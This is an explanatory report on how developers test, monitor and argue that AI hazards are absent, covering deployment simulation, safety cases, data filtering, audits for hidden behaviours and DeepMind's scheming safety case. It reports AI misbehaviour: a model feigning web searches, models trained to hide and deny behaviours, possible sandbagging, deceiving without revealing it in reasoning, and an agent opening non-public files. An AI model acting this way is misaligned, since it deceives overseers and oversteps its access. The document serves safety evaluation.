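OpenAI's June 2026 post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger, according to OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, the worst was a factor of 21, for a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed the simulation and then exceeded the limit more than threefold in real use.

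Most of the largest errors seem to have come from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. They estimate that if the simulation had copied the real setting perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

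The simulation's forecasts were better than those from OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the usual test did so in 7. The simulation was less clearly better than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

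Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between models, which favours the simple assumption that rates stay the same. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. However, a developer can't identify those cases before release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

The method was much better at avoiding evaluation awareness. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to produce all the conversations and tests below, and a separate copy to judge whether each looked like a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised a test.

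| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in ability tests |
| The reasoning discusses how the model is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The separate copy seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its near-perfect score shows that a model can easily recognise conventional tests when asked to, but the model taking the test may not have done so unprompted. The last two rows come closer to showing that it did. The close match between real and simulated conversations is encouraging. However, a giveaway in a few simulated conversations would hardly change the averages, and a later model may detect clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

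Replaying the work of agents is harder, because an agent's next step may depend on files, websites and other programs that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, in a test based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judging model, given a real and a simulated continuation side by side, picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator extra material, including the original session and a copy of the code from that time, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

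Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. An outside auditor could use this approach to roughly check a developer's claims about ordinary chat.

### What past conversations can't reveal

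OpenAI says it can't expect deployment simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a behaviour is rarer than that would take about 600,000 replies without it. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 500 times in 100 million messages. OpenAI also gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. For hazards this rare, OpenAI still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour may help, but they depend on assumptions too.

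Old conversations also reflect what people wanted from the old model. A criminal who found it useless for hacking had little reason to keep asking, and might come back when a more capable one is available. OpenAI recognises that a more capable model, a new tool or a change in the product could alter what users send. The forecasts worked across releases within the GPT-5 series, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that they would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

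The data don't cover several other hazards. The main study left out business customers, outside developers' software, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files. It replayed only one reply at a time, so it couldn't show how a user and the new model might gradually lead each other into harmful behaviour, although early experiments with longer replays didn't improve the forecasts. OpenAI also can't replay conversations with a stolen model that someone runs privately, because it has no record of them.

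The search for new kinds of misbehaviour may also miss some. Williams and colleagues report that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. This is a useful positive control, but it is the only one, and the behaviour was fairly common. One success in one try is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%. The graders also use the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so they would miss it more often if future models learned to deceive without revealing it in that reasoning.

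### Watching the model after release

Monitoring after release examines real requests, so it doesn't depend on test requests resembling them. It also covers far more requests than testing does. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations should happen about ten times in 100 million, which gives a monitor several chances to find it. By then the harm may already have been done, so monitoring can't justify the original release, though it can correct a mistaken claim that the behaviour is absent.

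A monitor has a detection rate like any other test. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed. A model deliberately doing harm might also assess its own conversations as harmless.

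False alarms are also a problem because they can far outnumber correct flags when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. The monitor would flag about 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A correct flag may go unread unless someone can sort through the false ones.

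The lack of known incidents, which developers sometimes cite as evidence of safety, can be weak evidence. An incident becomes known only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the model, tells the developer and makes it public. If each step happens half the time, about 6% of incidents become known, and ten independent incidents would produce no public report about half the time. The absence of reports would then be only about twice as likely if no incidents had occurred as if ten had.

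Reports can also arrive late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it only in August, so a July count of the company's known incidents would have omitted it.

Anthropic took longer to notice a gap in its own safeguards, on platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this raised real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". The February report had not considered these platforms, so the lack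 of known problems there was not evidence that they were safe.

Reviewing old records can help if outsiders know which records the company searched. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models in connection with three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked what period, models and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. If all three incidents were among those runs, the rate is about one in 47,000. That rate can't be applied to other runs until someone answers the question about what the reviewed runs covered.

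Companies also differ in how much they disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits Anthropic with publishing a lot of new information that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A company that searches hard and publishes what it finds can therefore look more dangerous than one that does neither.

A lack of user complaints is better evidence that a product works than that nobody is misusing it. A bookkeeper who gets a wrong ledger has good reason to complain, so a month of heavy use without complaints is decent evidence that the model works, at least for errors that bookkeepers notice. But someone who gets help with an attack has good reason not to report it. To use a month without detected misuse as evidence against misuse, a developer could plant known harmful conversations in the monitored traffic and count how many its staff find, including the reviewers who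 read flagged conversations.

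## Judging the whole argument for absence

A developer who has tried hard to elicit a hazard, counted the clean trials and made the tests realistic still has to show that this evidence, taken together, supports the claim that the hazard is absent. A long run of clean trials, for example, shows little if the test tasks are unrelated to real break-ins. Engineers in several industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

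*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares arguing that an AI system is safe to explaining why a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is a baby. Other arguments are like saying that he is in jail (safeguards restrain the model), that he doesn't steal (the model behaves well), or that the head of security vouches for him (a trustworthy AI adviser says the model is safe).

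### The steps of an inability argument

The developer of the hacking model would first list the ways the model could cause harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes each route to harm by its attacker, method and target. One example is a technically trained person with no hacking experience who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in a country's critical infrastructure. The developer would test at least the easiest routes, because a model that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with harder ones.

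A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might fail. The obvious defeater for the list is a route that nobody thought of. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list may omit them. A model may also be bad at attacks that people find easy and good at ones they find hard, so testing the routes that are easiest for people could be falsely reassuring.

Nobody can list attacks of a completely new kind, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a way to take the model offline quickly to deal with them. But the harm may happen faster than anyone can respond, nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

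Next, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for each route, since it can't test the model by having it attack a real power grid. Goemans's team suggests exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text in a practice system. They would set the limit by testing people, and the model would pass as safe if untrained people using it still scored below apprentices in cybersecurity. One defeater is that a developer eager to release may pick tasks its model happens to be bad at. Another is that scoring abilities separately can miss how they combine, as when a model that can't finish any attack alone supplies the step its user is missing.

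The model then has to fail these tasks even after strong elicitation. Clymer and colleagues regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available method, but they list several ways it can fail. There may be too few examples, the training may go wrong, the model may be able to succeed only by a method nobody demonstrated, or an advanced model may resist the training. Attackers may also have better examples than the evaluators, such as a state's private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues would allow for this by setting the limit low enough that a modest improvement after release wouldn't make the model dangerous.

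Finally, the result has to hold for as long as the model is in use. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompts and scaffolding, plus further training with more than 10% of the original training compute. Improvements beyond that allowance require a new safety case. Clymer and colleagues would measure the margin with easier versions of each task. For example, a model that can't exploit a ten-year-old flaw is further from taking over an updated network than a model that gets halfway into one. The defeater is an improvement larger than the allowance. Improvements can be large, as with the scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%.

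### When every step has to hold

The conclusion follows only if all four steps hold. If dᵢ is the chance that step i fails, then

P(all steps hold) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the four steps, the chance that all four hold is between 80% and 95%. It is about 81% if the steps fail independently, and 95% only if they always fail together. To be 99% sure of the whole argument with independent steps, the developer has to be about 99.75% sure of each one. If a step fails, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be harmless for some other reason.

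Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets an illustrative limit of one chance in 10 million per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Expert judgements that are each 95% likely to be right can't establish a probability that low. Goemans and colleagues use a verbal standard instead, because they think a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently provide. They still want future safety cases to give a probability for each step, which would at least show readers where the argument is weakest.

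A presence claim needs no list of routes and no forecast of future tools, because one verified break-in is enough. A claim that the model can cause real harm needs more evidence, because success at the test task must be sufficient for causing that harm. For an inability argument, the task must instead be necessary for the harm, so that failure rules the harm out. Passing a quiz on basic virology might be necessary for making a virus, but it clearly isn't sufficient, since many people who could pass the quiz couldn't make one.

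Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments are practical and can be very strong, but will stop working as models improve. A model that could do half of all economically valuable mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains that when developers can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, they have to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm.

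### Evidence from the training data

A failed task is more convincing evidence of absence if something other than poor elicitation explains the failure, such as the model never having seen the information it would need. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch, some on a large collection of text and others on the same collection without documents that mentioned topics related to biological weapons. The stricter of two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters each.

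O'Brien's team measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice quiz on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The quiz could have hidden the effect of filtering, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the filtering had no visible effect on their general knowledge.

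The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added only after the main training. Attackers can usually undo those safeguards within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit-breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated text from Wikipedia.

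This is better evidence of absence than a refusal or a low score, because somebody tried to restore the knowledge and it didn't come back easily. But it is evidence about what the model knows, not about whether it can help an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore still help an attacker, although the attacker could also search without it. Adding circuit-breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

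O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the quiz and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Their attacks show only that the knowledge is at least this easy to restore, because someone else might find a better method.

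Later work suggests that the effect of filtering depends heavily on what data the attacker has. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models that process protein sequences. The filtered model scored 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model on tasks involving viruses, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. After further training on the withheld data, it scored 0.025 higher than the unfiltered model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers only fine-tuned the filtered model on a mixture of viral and non-viral data, it remained 0.063 behind an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning (95% interval 0.033 to 0.097). Filtering therefore left a lasting gap when the attacker had limited data, but no measurable gap when the attacker had everything the developer had removed.

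The developer's timing also matters because an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). This favours filtering the data before training, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that good labels are hard to get for such large datasets, and that filtering fails if the developer identifies only half of the harmful samples. *DETER* (2026) cites more encouraging results, in which removing individual tokens instead of whole documents worked better as models grew and tolerated some labelling errors. Filtering does not prevent a model from using a hazardous document that somebody gives it.

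### Searching for hidden behaviours

Filtering seems to work less well for propensities. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and suspect this is because a propensity, unlike a technical fact, doesn't depend on a small set of documents. To argue that a model has no hidden propensity, a developer has to search for one, and the argument depends on how often such searches find a propensity that exists.

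In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model and named ten behaviours it might be hiding. The search counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

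With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its searches. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity did less well overall. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, but made little difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which adjusted the model's internal activity to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

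Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee stronger evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful clues, but the investigator ignored them, lost them among irrelevant ones or failed to interpret them. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model with a limited amount of text in which to think, so a better investigator might do more with the same tools.

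The choice of tool also matters because different tools detect different behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 searches, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When the researchers gave it transcripts from an automated testing program, it found the concern for animals in 37 searches and the deference in 41. An auditor who used only one method and reported only its average success rate would mislead readers about how well the search covered any particular behaviour.

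Even if the best tool never raised a false alarm, its 58% detection rate would give a likelihood ratio of 0.42 when an auditor finds nothing. That would lower the probability that an unfamiliar model has a hidden behaviour from 50% to only about 30%. The real drop is probably smaller, because a grader who knew the answer checked the ten guesses in the experiment, whereas an auditor would have to work out which of ten suspicions, if any, was true. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

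The same tools are more useful for showing that a hazardous behaviour is present. If a reading of the model's internal activity suggests a secret loyalty, the auditor can write prompts that test for it.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument is that a scheming model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

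Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that the test results moderately support the narrow claims that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the broader claims that it lacks them in actual use. The reviewers didn't attach numbers to "moderate" and "weak" because they thought any likelihood ratios would be too subjective.

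Much of the gap between the two judgements comes from what the tests left out. The reviewers considered the tests of situational awareness narrow, and the tests of stealth less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also hadn't said whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software around it, so the tested system might be weaker than the one DeepMind's staff would use.

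DeepMind only needed to show that the model lacked either stealth or situational awareness, so testing for both should have helped. If it were 80% sure that the model lacked each ability, and the two judgements were independent, it would be 96% sure that at least one was missing. But the judgements may not be independent, because a model that hid its abilities could fail both sets of tests. If there were a 10% chance of that, these tests couldn't make DeepMind more than 90% sure, however many tasks it added.

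The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In each case a single change got past ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it, and a misaligned model with similar access might be able to cause severe harm in the same way. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe financial harm.

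The argument's setting and period of validity were also unclear. DeepMind said its argument covered "internal deployment", but didn't specify whether that meant a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also didn't say what would make the argument expire. The argument depends on the model lacking situational awareness, among other abilities, but the developer is working to increase situational awareness because it makes a product more useful.

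Some of this criticism may be harsher than the safety case deserves. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the standards of a release. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them before the project began and was given a chance to comment on a draft. In the safety case, DeepMind acknowledged several defeaters but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

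The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, which made their review possible. A developer that had published only its scores would have been much harder to criticise.

### What developers' reports leave out

Many reports give scores without explaining why those scores imply safety. In 2025 OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities partly because they didn't do well enough on professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. Readers can't tell whether that correction matters unless they know which result would count as dangerous.

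Some 2026 reports are better in this respect. Anthropic reported a twofold margin, a definite result that outsiders could argue about, although much of the evidence was redacted. OpenAI didn't treat GPT-5.3-Codex's failures on long attack scenarios as proof that the model was safe, but it attached no probability to the phrase "cannot rule out".

Basic numbers are often missing as well. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, including the old Claude 2 document, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur also says that laboratories routinely build models with known abilities but almost never report how often their tests detect those abilities.

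### A checklist for a null result

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for reporting a failure to find a hazard, and argues that developers already have the data to fill it in. The table is a shorter version, completed for an invented model called Kestrel. Kestrel's developer wants to make the earlier claim that an untrained user could take over a small company's updated network in at most 1 attempt in 1,000.

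| What to report | Entry for Kestrel |
|---|---|
| Claim | Untrained user, listed tools, 24 hours and $1,000 per attempt, at most 0.1% of attempts succeed |
| Procedure | 20 approaches devised by experts, 25 separate attempts with each, all planned in advance |
| Result | 0 break-ins in 500 attempts |
| Correlation | 0.1 between attempts that use the same approach |
| 95% upper bound | 0.6% if the attempts are independent, 1.2% after allowing for correlation |
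| Positive control | A model with known ability broke in on 90 of 100 attempts |
| False alarms | None in 100 attempts by an older, much weaker model |
| Resemblance to real use | Unknown, because there is no record of real attackers' requests |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if anyone retrains the model or adds a tool |

The correlation has to come from the positive control or an assumption, because a run with no break-ins can't show whether break-ins would have clustered. The control shows that the test could detect a break-in, but not that Kestrel tried as hard as the control did.

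Kestrel's result doesn't support its developer's claim, because a bound of 1.2% is 12 times the promised maximum. The developer can run thousands more attempts, preferably with new approaches, or make a weaker claim. The possible verdicts are that testers found the hazard, did not find it with a stated effort, bounded it below a stated rate, or could not assess it. Kestrel's verdict is "bounded below 1.2%", but only for attempts drawn from the same mix of approaches as the tests. For attempts by real users, whose mix nobody knows, the verdict is "not found with a stated effort".

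A change in one entry can change the verdict for the tested attempts.

| What happened in the test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One attempt succeeded, and a second tester reproduced it | Found |
| All 500 planned attempts failed, and the positive control succeeded | Bounded below 1.2% |
| All 500 failed, but one expert steered them and learned from each | Not found with stated effort |
| All 500 failed, and so did the positive control | Not assessable |

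The 500 attempts in the third row count as a single campaign, so the developer can't calculate a rate from them but can still report the expert's skill, time and budget. "Found" in the first row means that Kestrel has the ability, not that its rate is above 1 in 1,000.

"Not assessable" is also the right verdict when the claimed rate is too low to test with any feasible number of trials. Kaur wants developers to say then that clean tests can't settle the question, and to name the other evidence they rely on. For a hazard that requires specialised knowledge, that evidence might include filtered training data and the results of attempts to restore what the filter removed.

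The seller of the bookkeeping model needs a much shorter list: the task, the setup, proof that the invoices were new, and one checked ledger. The seller can give another demonstration if that check turns out to be worthless. But if Kestrel's test turns out to be worthless and its developer bears the burden of proof, the developer has to treat the model as hazardous until somebody repairs the test.
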